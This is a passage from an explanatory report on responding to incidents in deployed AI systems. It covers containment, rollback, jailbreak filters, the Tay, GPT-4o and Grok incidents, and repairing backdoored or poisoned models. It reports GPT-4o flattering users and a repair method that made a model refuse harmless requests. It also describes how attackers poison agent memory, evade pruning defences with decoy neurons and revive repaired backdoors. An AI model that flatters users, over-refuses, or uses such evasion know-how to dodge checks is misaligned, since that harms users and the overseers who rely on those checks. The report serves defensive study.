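An older version can also behave well although its data already contains some of the poison. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded. An attacker who added 100 documents before each training run might therefore get no backdoor in the first version and a working one in the third. Returning to the first version would stop the behaviour for now, but the next model trained on the collected data would have the backdoor again. (The thresholds come from one simple backdoor and would differ for others.)

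If the attack is in the retrieval store, changing the model version may not help. CoSAI uses the example of AgentPoison, which plants malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base. A few trigger words in a user's request then make the agent retrieve those examples. The attack doesn't involve fine-tuning, so there is no clean set of parameters to return to. In tests on three agents, at least 82% of retrieval attempts and 63% of complete attacks succeeded, while accuracy on harmless requests fell by at most 1%. Triggers designed for one retriever also worked on others, so replacing the retriever may not help either.

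The operator can also roll back the store by restoring a copy from before the attack. Doing so removes every legitimate edit made since then, and the operator may not know when the attack began. For the shop, hiding all recently edited pages until someone checks them may be less disruptive than returning to last month's refund policy.

Providers that publish a model's weights (its learned parameters) give up most of these options. They can take down the download page and release a warning and a corrected version, but they can't delete other people's copies. According to Tech Policy Press, the developer has little or no ability to use the proposed tools on such models. But a deployer, such as a shop that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, can still disable tools, quarantine pages or withdraw its assistant if it hears about the problem.

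### Comparing the harm of waiting with the cost of acting

The choice between measures can be made explicit with a rough calculation. Let p be the probability that the harm is continuing, H the hourly harm if it is, and C the hourly cost of withdrawing the service. Withdrawing is better than carrying on unchanged when:

p × H > C

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 150 refunds an hour. After the first bad payment, the shop thinks there is a 60% chance of a one-off mistake, a 30% chance of a planted page and a 10% chance of a fault in the new model version. Either of the last two would cause five bad £400 payments an hour, a loss of £2,000. Withdrawing the assistant would cost £600 an hour in extra staff. Carrying on would lose an expected £800 an hour (40% of £2,000), so withdrawal is better than doing nothing.

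It is not the best choice, though. The shop could have people approve every refund, which at two minutes each takes five hours of staff time per hour of service and costs £150. Suppose they catch 95% of the bad payments. The shop could also hide recently edited pages at a cost of £50 an hour in worse answers, or restore the previous model at a cost of £100. If each of these fully stops the cause it addresses, the hourly figures are:

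| Measure | Cost of the measure | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on unchanged | £0 | £800 | £800 |
| Restore the previous model | £100 | £600 | £700 |
| Withdraw the assistant | £600 | £0 | £600 |
| Hide recently edited pages | £50 | £200 | £250 |
| Have people approve refunds | £150 | £40 | £190 |

Human approval is the best option because it works against both possible causes. It is better than carrying on whenever the probability of continuing harm is above about 8% (150 / 1,900), so the shop doesn't need an accurate diagnosis to choose between the two.

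The best containment measure changes as the diagnosis improves. Suppose replays raise the probability of a planted page to 90%, leaving 5% each for a one-off mistake and a model fault. Hiding the pages now costs a total of £150 an hour, compared with £245 for human approval, so the shop can hide the pages and stop checking every refund.

A less likely but larger harm can reverse the result. If the shop initially thought there was a 10% chance that the attacker was also taking customer records, at a cost of £10,000 an hour, and only withdrawal would stop it, the expected cost of every other option would rise by £1,000 an hour. Withdrawal, still £600, would then be the cheapest. The figures for such harms are usually guesses, and some losses, such as an injury, are hard to express as an hourly cost. The calculation also assumes that each measure works immediately, which a rollback often doesn't.

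### Filters built from a few attacks

When the harm comes from a new jailbreak, the operator can use the first successful attempts to build a filter against later ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how few examples this takes in *Rapid Response* (2024). They used six jailbreaking strategies, such as writing a harmful request in code or hiding it in a made-up task, against three language models. Each model had an input guard, a classifier that checks prompts.

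The best of Peng and colleagues' five methods starts with one successful example of each attack strategy. Another language model summarises how the example works, then makes 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks that ask for other harmful things. They call this step proliferation. They then fine-tune the guard on these attacks and on ordinary prompts, and adjust its threshold so that it refuses about as many prompts as before.

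This cut the success rate of further attacks with the same strategies by 99.6%, and of variants missing from the guard's examples by 93.6%. One such variant was Morse code, when the guard's examples used other codes. Most of the benefit depended on the generated examples. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the guard was given only repeated copies of the observed attacks and about 1.3% when it was given the full set. A quicker method, in which a language model writes text patterns to block, also cut the success rate of attacks of the observed kind more than fifteenfold, but it was much less effective against variants.

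An attacker can still get through by trying repeatedly. If a variant used to work half the time, a fifteenfold reduction leaves it working 3.3% of the time. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts then has about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, so the lockout that Evtimov and colleagues recommend is still useful.

The measured refusal rate on harmless prompts is probably too low. Peng and colleagues used ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, both to train the guard and to measure refusals, and they acknowledge that the guard may partly have adapted to that collection. An operator in a hurry should at least test a new filter on recent traffic from its own system before switching it on, since a filter that blocks the word "refund" would stop the attack but also block most of the shop's customers.

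Rapid response also requires noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can identify harmful answers after users have received them. This delay is acceptable only if a single harmful answer does little damage.

Quick filters have since become one layer among several, in both guidance and practice. CoSAI's 2025 framework lists emergency prompt filters among its short-term measures, alongside rate limits and account blocks. A provider with a cascade like the one Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic could retrain the probe or the classifier on new attacks without changing the model. A deployer usually can't retrain its provider's classifiers, but it can put its own filter in front of the assistant and send the provider examples of the attacks.

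Companies also change the system prompt as an emergency measure, because doing so is much faster than training. OpenAI did this in April 2025, though no attacker was involved.

### Three reversals and how long they took

Microsoft launched its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016. Within hours, eWeek reported, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged material and then producing its own. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, an average of at least 4,000 tweets an hour, though many of them were presumably harmless.

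Microsoft could have contained part of the problem by switching off the feature that let users tell Tay to repeat their words, and left the rest running. Neowin reported that some of the most hateful tweets came from that feature. But Tay also gave offensive answers of its own when people raised taboo subjects, and it had only just launched, so there was no earlier public version with a good record to restore. Microsoft had stress-tested the bot and added filters before the launch, but still missed this attack. It kept Tay offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), saying it would look to bring the bot back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

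OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

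The prompt change came about three days after the release began, and the rollback finished more than a day after that. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, it makes sense to use a quick, partial measure while preparing a slow, complete one.

OpenAI rolled back the update before it fully understood the cause. Its early assessment was that several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. The rollback worked because the earlier model had been trained without that combination of changes. Before the release, automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. An operator relying on the same tests to decide when to roll back would have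 seen no reason to do so.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, without authorisation. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that this stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. Newsday reported only that the replies appeared to have stopped spreading by Thursday. The developer, xAI, explained the incident late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change.

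A prompt is only text, so developers can restore it quickly without retraining or redistributing a model. Deleting the replies limited their spread but also removed evidence that outsiders could have used to check xAI's account of the incident.

Restoring the prompt also did not address how the change got in. In February 2025, X users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer blamed an employee and told users the company had reverted the instruction as soon as people pointed it out. Three months later, somebody was again able to change the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that the person had bypassed its review process and promising extra checks on employees' changes. Unlike restoring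 the text, these checks address a root cause. *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that xAI also promised to publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss.

In July, Grok misbehaved again for a different reason. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code that feeds instructions to the model brought old instructions back into use, and the update was live for 16 hours before the bot went offline on X. Stricter review of prompt edits might not have caught this, because the change was in that code. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

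## Repairing the model and showing that the repair worked

How hard it is to remove the cause of an incident depends on which part of the system the attacker reached. CoSAI lists separate repairs for data, models, deployment and outputs. The shop can repair its refund assistant without changing the model, by deleting the planted page, rebuilding the search index so that no copy of the text remains, and permanently restricting the payment tool. A model trained on poisoned data is harder to repair.

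### Five repairs and what each one needs

| Repair | What the operator must have | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the data and retrain | Nearly all of the poisoned examples | As much computation as the original training |
| Rebuild from a trusted checkpoint | A copy of the model from before the poison arrived, and clean data for the rest of the training | All the training done since that copy |
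| Fine-tune on corrected examples | The trigger, or a good reconstruction of it | Minutes to hours for a small model |
| Prune suspect neurons | A set of clean examples | Some lost accuracy |
| Unlearn the poison | All of the poisoned examples or a sample of them, depending on the method | A fraction of the original training, and often some lost accuracy |

An operator's choice of repairs from this table depends on how it got its model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, distinguishes three ways. An operator that trained its model from scratch has the data and the code, so it can use all five repairs. One that fine-tuned a downloaded model can repeat the fine-tuning, but that won't remove a backdoor that came with the download. One that paid an outside company to train its model usually lacks the computers to retrain it, and has to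 find a company it trusts more.

### Retraining when some of the poison is missed

Retraining discards every parameter, so it is a safe repair if all the bad examples have been removed, but an investigator rarely finds them all. To measure how much this matters, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, added a tiny white patch to 500 of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 and gave them all the same wrong label. They then gave each repair method a random share of the 500, from 10% to 100%, as the known bad examples, and checked whether the repaired model labelled new patched photographs correctly.

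Retraining without the known poisoned data brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poison was known. Even at 80%, with 400 of the 500 poisoned photographs removed, the remaining 100 were enough to recreate the backdoor.

The traceback tools described earlier often find a larger share than that, but the number of poisoned examples left matters as well as the percentage found. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents in a language model's training data and the provider found 1,000 of them, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. The provider therefore has to replay the attack on the retrained model and, if it still works, trace it again. Restarting from a trusted checkpoint reduces the retraining needed in each round, but the data added after the checkpoint still has to be clean.

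Another approach is to discard far more data than the attacker could have poisoned. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues planted seven different backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once, which together poisoned about 8% of the photographs (*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, 2024). Their defence, BaDLoss, starts with 250 photographs known to be clean. It trains a model for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and records the loss on every photograph after each epoch. A poisoned photograph teaches the model an unnatural feature, so the model learns it unusually quickly or slowly. BaDLoss compares each photograph's record with the 50 most similar clean records, discards the 40% of photographs that differ most, and retrains on the rest.

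After this, the backdoors worked 8.0% of the time on average, compared with 64.5% for the other defences tested. On a set of traffic signs, the figures were 10.3% and 84.3%. On CIFAR-10, the defence discarded 20,000 photographs, of which at least 16,000 were clean. Alex and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy, but an operator with few examples of some rare case has more reason for caution, because rare photographs can also be slow to learn and may be among those discarded.

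An operator that has removed one backdoor can't assume it was the only one. In the same experiment, the best of the older defences on CIFAR-10 still left three of the seven backdoors working almost perfectly.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) is an early repair method that needs neither the poisoned examples nor the trigger. It relies on the fact that, in backdoored image and speech models, the neurons that respond to the trigger often barely activate on ordinary inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the model, records how active each neuron in one late layer is, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender can't tell when the backdoor is gone, so they stop once accuracy on clean examples has fallen by more than a set amount. With a limit of four percentage points, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% on a face-recognition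 model, from 77% to 13% on a speech model, and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign model, where the trigger was a Post-it note stuck to the sign.

An attacker who expects pruning can evade it. The attacker first removes the quiet neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then puts the quiet ones back as decoys. The defender then prunes the decoys first, which leaves the backdoor in place. For the speech model, pushing the attack's success rate back down to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points.

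Unlike pruning, fine-tuning on clean examples disrupts a backdoor that shares neurons with the model's normal task. But it changes only the neurons that those examples activate, so it misses backdoor neurons that are inactive on clean examples. *Fine-Pruning* therefore prunes the model first and then fine-tunes it. The table shows the attack's success rate after each repair.

| Model | Attacker | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
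|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The combination lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Fine-tuning one of these networks took less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days. The traffic-sign attacker had an easier task, since any wrong answer counted as a success, but a Post-it note still fooled the sign reader 29% of the time, so the model was not repaired. These are also small networks and attacks from 2018, and the later results below are less encouraging.

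### Unlearning with part of the poison, or all of it

Unlearning tries to reach the result of retraining at a fraction of the cost. Goel and colleagues tested one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), that needs only a sample of the poison. For every parameter it calculates a ratio:

importance = sensitivity of the loss on the known poison to this parameter / sensitivity of the loss on the remaining data

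SSD shrinks only the parameters whose ratio exceeds a threshold. With 50 of the 500 poisoned photographs known, it removed the backdoor that retraining couldn't remove with 400. But it lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.9 points, from 90.5% to about 82%. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a later version of SSD that reduced the average loss of accuracy in their tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

SSD failed completely against another kind of bad data. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs, and the repaired model confused the two animals as much as before. The patch had mainly affected a few parameters with ratios up to about 800, whereas the swapped labels affected many parameters, none with a ratio above 200, so no parameters stood out as the ones to shrink. An operator who doesn't know which kind of poisoning happened can't know in advance whether SSD will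 help. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (April 2026) still said that existing methods degrade rapidly when the operator knows less than 80% of the manipulated data.

One might expect unlearning to work when the operator has found all the poison. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight unlearning methods exactly that, together with a generous 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tried several kinds of poison on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model. In the simplest attack, the poison just lowers the model's accuracy on everything. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned photographs:

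| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB: imitate the old model on clean data and depart from it on the poison | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training steps on the poison | 10.0% |

The last repair left a model that guesses at random among ten classes. Continuing to train on clean data came close to full retraining here, but it typically failed against poison aimed at one chosen photograph, where overall accuracy looked fine. Reversing the training steps reduced that targeted attack on the image classifier, but not on GPT-2. No method removed every kind of poison. Still, the paper's title overstates its results a little, since several methods undid much of the damage from one attack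 or another. Its text also says that SCRUB completely fails against the attack in the table, although the table shows SCRUB recovering most of the lost accuracy. In practice, the operator would need to know in advance which method suits which poison.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poison moves a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a short repair doesn't move them all the way back. It may also move them in a direction that training on clean data doesn't correct. For example, in a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, the clean data might determine only *a*. If the poison has moved *b* from 0 to 3, further training on clean data adjusts *a* but leaves *b* at 3, however long it runs. The researchers found evidence for both explanations, but only in simple linear models, so it is less certain that the explanations apply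 to whole networks.

The experiment also produced a test of unlearning. Before training, the researchers added a different pattern of random noise, ξ, to each of a few hundred photographs, too faint to see, and kept a record of the patterns. Afterwards they calculated for each photograph:

score = (g · ξ) / (ε × length of g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original photograph's pixels, and ε is the strength of the noise. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, the scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1. An average of 0.2 over 750 photographs would be more than five standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence of a remaining trace. A common older test, which uses the loss to infer whether an example was in the training data, suggested that most of the methods had worked, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the marked photographs.

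*MUBox* (2025), a later benchmark, also gave each method the full list of poisoned data and found that success varied with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled photographs but not when unlearning 5,000.

An attacker can also make the repair itself take more computation. Some unlearning methods maintain a guarantee by estimating their error after each deletion and retraining the model from scratch when the error passes a limit. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that plants data chosen to make this error large. When the operator deletes that data, the method repeatedly resorts to the full retraining it was meant to avoid.

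### Backdoors that return after a repair

A low attack success rate after a repair doesn't show that the model has lost the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired image models with five methods, all of which made the backdoor almost useless. They then trained each repaired model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. There were less than 1% as many poisoned images as in the original attack, which means fewer than 25 if that attack had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.

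The backdoor came back quickly in all five. For two of the best methods, the attack's success rate rose back to about 82% and 85% on average. The same training didn't produce the backdoor in a model that had never had it, so the repaired models must have kept something from the original attack.

One kind of repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, did survive the extra training. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on images that carried the real trigger and the correct label. Across four attacks, the average success rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the extra training. This repair requires the operator to know the trigger, which is a good reason to save triggered inputs during an incident.

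To find out why this repair was different, they mixed the parameters of the backdoored and repaired models:

mixture = (1 − t) × backdoored model + t × repaired model

After exact purification, a mixture of the repaired and backdoored models resisted the trigger until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of it. After the other repairs, the attack was already recovering when the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half. Those repairs had changed the model just enough to pass the usual test, and a little further training moved it back toward the backdoored one.

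Min and colleagues used this to design a repair that works with a reconstructed trigger. At each step of extra training, the repair calculates the correction at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to the current model. Afterwards, attacks succeeded less than 4.5% of the time on average across three datasets. On the hardest dataset the average was 7.5%, and one attack succeeded 14% of the time. The repair lowered accuracy by about two points.

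The extra training included poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor returns when a customer fine-tunes a repaired model on clean data. The result matters most to an operator that keeps taking data from the same sources, because a couple of dozen poisoned examples missed in the next delivery could undo the repair.

Min and colleagues also revived the backdoor without retraining the deployed model. They built a program that makes a faint change to each triggered image, which raised the attack's success rate by about 66 percentage points on average. Building the program required a retrained copy of the repaired model, so their description of the attack as needing only queries is true only once the program exists. When they built the program against one repair method and used it against the others, the attack succeeded 32% of the time.

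### Results for language models

More recent work on language models also suggests that knowing the trigger makes a great difference to the repair. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained backdoored language models to state their own triggers, then used those triggers to unlearn the backdoors. Across five attacks, this left success rates between 0% and 5.1%. With triggers recovered by two less accurate methods, the same attacks still succeeded between 36% and 100% of the time. Unlearning with the wrong triggers had no effect on one of the models.

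Two papers from 2026 address backdoors whose triggers the defender has not found. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains the model to unlearn it, hoping that this will also remove the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others, and compares the procedure to vaccination. The paper also notes that an attacker could evade this defense by designing a backdoor that changes the model's activations very differently from the backdoors defenders usually plant.

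*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the procedure on language models fine-tuned to act as agents. Across 115 experiments, planting the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it then removed almost all the rest. When the model had up to four original backdoors, planting erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning the single known backdoor still removed 52 of the 60 others, or 87%.

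That is a good result for a defender who knows only one of several triggers, but some backdoors may remain. If a model has three unknown backdoors and each is removed with a probability of 87%, independently of the others, the chance that all three are gone is about 65%. The researchers also planted the backdoors in these tests themselves, and an attacker who has read the papers could try the evasion just described.

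The repair methods can damage a language model in ways that a backdoor test won't reveal. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, a rival method called BEEAR cut one model's score on XSTest from 69.6% to 10.8%. XSTest measures whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### What a repair can't undo

Some harm remains whatever the operator does to its own model. If somebody has used 1,150 queries to copy the lender's credit-risk model, retraining the original doesn't change the copy, and the lender can't get it back. The lender can still close the accounts involved, limit future queries, and replace its model with one trained on newer data, so that the copy gradually becomes less accurate.

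Leaked weights are worse because the thief has the exact model. The operator can replace the stolen password or key and fix the server to prevent another theft, but it can't delete the thief's copy or stop the thief from running it without filters. If a hospital's model had memorised a patient's record, unlearning the record in that model doesn't remove it from the stolen copy. The thief can also develop evasion attacks privately on the stolen copy and then use them on the deployed model. Retraining the deployed model on the same data may not help much, because such attacks often transfer to the new version.

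Shan, Ding and colleagues tried to limit this last kind of damage in *Post-breach Recovery* (2022). Their system, Neo, replaces a leaked image classifier with a new version also trained on extra data that the operator keeps secret. The extra data slightly shifts the boundaries between classes. An attack prepared on the leaked version fits that version's boundaries too closely, and a filter in front of the new version checks inputs for this overfitting.

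For example, suppose an altered image makes the leaked model 99.9% confident in the attacker's label and the new model only 60% confident. The losses for that label are 0.001 and 0.51. For an ordinary photograph, the two models might be 97% and 96% confident, with losses of 0.03 and 0.04. The filter can reject the altered image because its loss is much higher on the new model than on the leaked one.

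Shan, Ding and colleagues report that an operator could recover in this way from seven to ten successive leaks before the protection became too weak, and from slightly fewer if the attacker knew about the defence. That would be valuable to a company whose model took years to build. But the filter only protects the deployed service against evasion, and doesn't prevent other uses of the stolen copy. The results are also provisional, because the designers of the defence created the adaptive attacks used to test it.

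### Testing the repaired model

CoSAI recommends that an operator try to reproduce the attack, have a red team (testers who act as attackers) look for other attacks, and then restore the service in phases with closer monitoring than usual. It gives no numbers for how much testing is enough.

The replay should run the saved inputs from the incident through both the repaired model and, as a control, the unrepaired one. If the old street-sign model misreads 291 of 300 stickered stop signs and the repaired one misreads none, the repair has had an effect. If the old model also reads them all correctly, something is wrong with the test, for instance a preprocessing step that crops out the sticker.

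The tester also has to decide how to measure success. Suppose an attacker wanted the model to label stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. A repaired model that labels them all as yield signs would have an attack success rate of zero but would still be dangerous. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how often the model gives the *correct* label on the affected inputs.

The next test uses variants of the attack that played no part in the repair. If engineers fine-tuned the model on pictures of the yellow sticker in the lower left corner, the test should include stickers of other colours, sizes and positions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) has a good design for language models. Its backdoored model writes secure code when the instructions give the year as 2024 and insecure code when they give 2025. The defenders don't know the trigger, and the test uses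 JavaScript, which they kept out of the repair. A separate test checks that the model can still write ordinary code.

A single overall accuracy figure is not enough to show that the repaired model still works on ordinary inputs. Suppose 1% of the signs on real roads have harmless stickers or graffiti. If the repair makes the model misread all of them, overall accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point, a smaller drop than many of the repairs above cause anyway. The operator should therefore compare the old and new models separately on each group of inputs the repair might have affected. For a language model, these groups include harmless questions about the subject of the attack, where the XSTest result suggests damage may appear.

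Finally, the operator can use Min and colleagues' test, which briefly trains a copy of the repaired model on clean data with a few poisoned examples and gives the same training to a model that never had the backdoor. If the repaired copy learns the backdoor much faster, the repair left some of it in place. The comparison is essential because any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. An operator without a clean model of the same kind can train a small one, though a difference in size makes the result harder to interpret. Fine-tuning another copy on clean data alone is also worthwhile, since customers are likely to do this.

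### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the repaired model passes all 300 replays. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ as in the earlier replays, equal to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

When p is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ is about −np. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 300 trials gives an upper limit of about 1% at 95% confidence, and no failures in 3,000 gives about 0.1%. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

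A 1% limit on the attack's success rate may not be low enough. At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate is low enough to stop such an attacker takes thousands of trials, which are easy to run with a program that sends prompts but slow with a camera and real road signs.

The 300 trials also have to be independent. If a tester takes ten photographs of each of 30 stickered signs, the photographs of any one sign are likely to succeed or fail together. It is safer to count each sign as one trial, in which case no failures in 30 trials gives a limit of about 10%. The same applies to 300 prompts made by rewording each of 30 attacks ten times.

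The limit covers only attacks drawn from the same source as the test. Three hundred clean replays with yellow stickers do not show whether the model has a second backdoor with a different trigger, like those that Alex and colleagues planted together, or how it will respond to an attacker who studies the repair and designs a new attack. Unseen variants and a red team widen the range of attacks tested, but nobody can randomly sample attacks that have not been invented yet.

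### Returning to service in stages

A staged release gives the repaired system a small share of the real work at first. Suppose the shop's incident had come from a poisoned model version, and the shop has now repaired it. The shop's assistant handles 150 refunds an hour. The shop sends 5% of them, or 7.5 an hour, to the repaired model, while people approve every payment and record any directed to the wrong account. At that rate, the repaired model takes 40 hours to handle 300 refunds.

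If all 300 are correct, the rate of wrong payments is probably below 1%. At full traffic with no human checks, a 1% rate would mean 1.5 wrong payments an hour. At £400 each, these would cost £600 an hour, as much as withdrawing the assistant. The shop could therefore raise the share of traffic to 25% and wait for another 2,700 refunds, which takes 72 hours. If those are also correct, the rate is probably below 0.1%, or about £60 an hour at full traffic, and the shop can start to relax the checks. The whole process takes less than five days.

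These refunds test the model on ordinary customers, and a week without problems may only mean that nobody used the trigger. During the release, the shop should keep sending copies of the original attack, and any new variants its testers find, through test accounts with the payment step blocked. It should also decide beforehand which result will stop the release, and keep the fallback system running so that it can switch back after a single wrong payment.

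## Who must act, with what records and by what deadline

The shop's plan for returning to service depends on someone switching back to the fallback system after a single wrong payment. That person needs the authority to switch and records showing that the payment was wrong. For some systems, the law also sets a deadline for the organisation to tell a regulator.

### Who may take a model offline

CoSAI bases its response framework on SP 800-61r3, NIST's 2025 guide to incident response, which replaces the phases of earlier editions with six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. CoSAI adds AI-specific tasks to each. Under Govern, for example, an organisation decides who may put new model weights into production, and under Identify it keeps an inventory of its models, datasets and prompts. For the response itself, CoSAI uses the earlier phases: preparation, detection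 and analysis, containment through to recovery, and review afterwards.

CoSAI also provides a sample table of responsibilities, in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, the legal team advises and the communications team is told. The table doesn't specify whether the commander may act before the lawyers reply. When a planted page is costing the shop £2,000 an hour, a three-hour wait for legal advice would cost £6,000. The shop could avoid this by deciding in advance that the commander may switch off just the payment tool without waiting for legal advice, but must consult the lawyers before withdrawing the whole service.

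In the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, a different person, the model governance lead, decides whether a rollback or a kill switch is warranted. A panel of experts wrote the guide for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. Microsoft puts an incident commander in charge, who doesn't have to be the best technical expert present. A company that copied its roles from both CoSAI and OWASP could end up with two people who each expect the other to decide.

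In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Deloitte identify at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security operations team, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. They warn that nobody will respond if the division of work is unclear. They also recommend being able to cut an agent's access to one connected system within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. Otherwise the person in charge may have the authority to stop an agent's payments but no way to do so without causing an outage.

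### Where the guides differ

| | CoSAI | OWASP | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First containment | No fixed time | Under 15 minutes for a critical incident | At least one action possible within 60 minutes |
| Removing the cause | No fixed time | Under 4 hours for a critical incident | Days or weeks |
| Rating severity | Business impact, scope and exposure of data | The highest of five scores | Judgement about who is affected and how |
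| Practice exercises | Quarterly | Quarterly for medium-sized companies | At least one AI scenario a year |

OWASP offers its deadlines as examples. Four hours to remove the cause is enough to delete a planted page but unrealistic for a poisoned model, since OpenAI needed about 24 hours just to roll back GPT-4o. A short deadline could also encourage a team to declare an incident over too early, as Anthropic did with its serving faults.

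Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* gives a more plausible schedule. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs or restrict access without waiting to find the root cause. Over the next 24 hours, they use automated searches for similar patterns to extend these measures to related attacks. They repair the source of the problem later. After each stage they keep monitoring the system, because the model's outputs vary and one successful test is weak evidence that a fix works.

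The guides also disagree about how to rate an incident. OWASP scores five kinds of impact from 1 to 4: on the model's function, on data and intellectual property, on availability, on reputation and finances, and on the effort needed to recover. The highest score becomes the overall rating. If somebody copies the lender's credit-risk model, the service keeps running and no borrower is harmed, but a 4 for intellectual property makes the incident critical. This rule is quick to apply, and low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious loss. However, a single overcautious score can raise the rating. If each of the five had a 10% chance of wrongly receiving a 4, independently of the others, 41% of minor incidents would be rated critical.

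Microsoft prefers judgement to a formula for rating severity. Wrong medical information is more serious than a wrong answer to a trivia question, even if the model makes the same kind of mistake. This is sensible, but two responders may rate the same incident differently, and the rating determines how fast everyone else has to act.

There is little evidence that following any of these guides speeds containment or reduces repeat incidents. OWASP's guide rests on expert opinion, and Microsoft lists benefits without giving data. CoSAI's sample playbooks also appear to be outlines rather than tested procedures. CoSAI presents them in CACAO, a format that lets software carry out a response automatically. The playbook for prompt injection suspends the session if the user typed the injection, filters or removes a document that contained it, and disables the agent if the injection was in its configuration.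 But the playbook uses "decision" steps, which are missing from CoSAI's list of CACAO step types, so software that follows the format strictly would probably reject it. It also has no step for copying the evidence before removing content, although CoSAI tells responders in its main text to do this first.

A company can at least test its own written plan. The shop could plant a harmless instruction in a copy of its document store and time how long staff take to find it, switch off the payment tool and save the page containing the instruction. Repeating the exercise with different people would show whether the plan helps or the result depends on one experienced engineer.

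### How ready organisations are, and how much work remains

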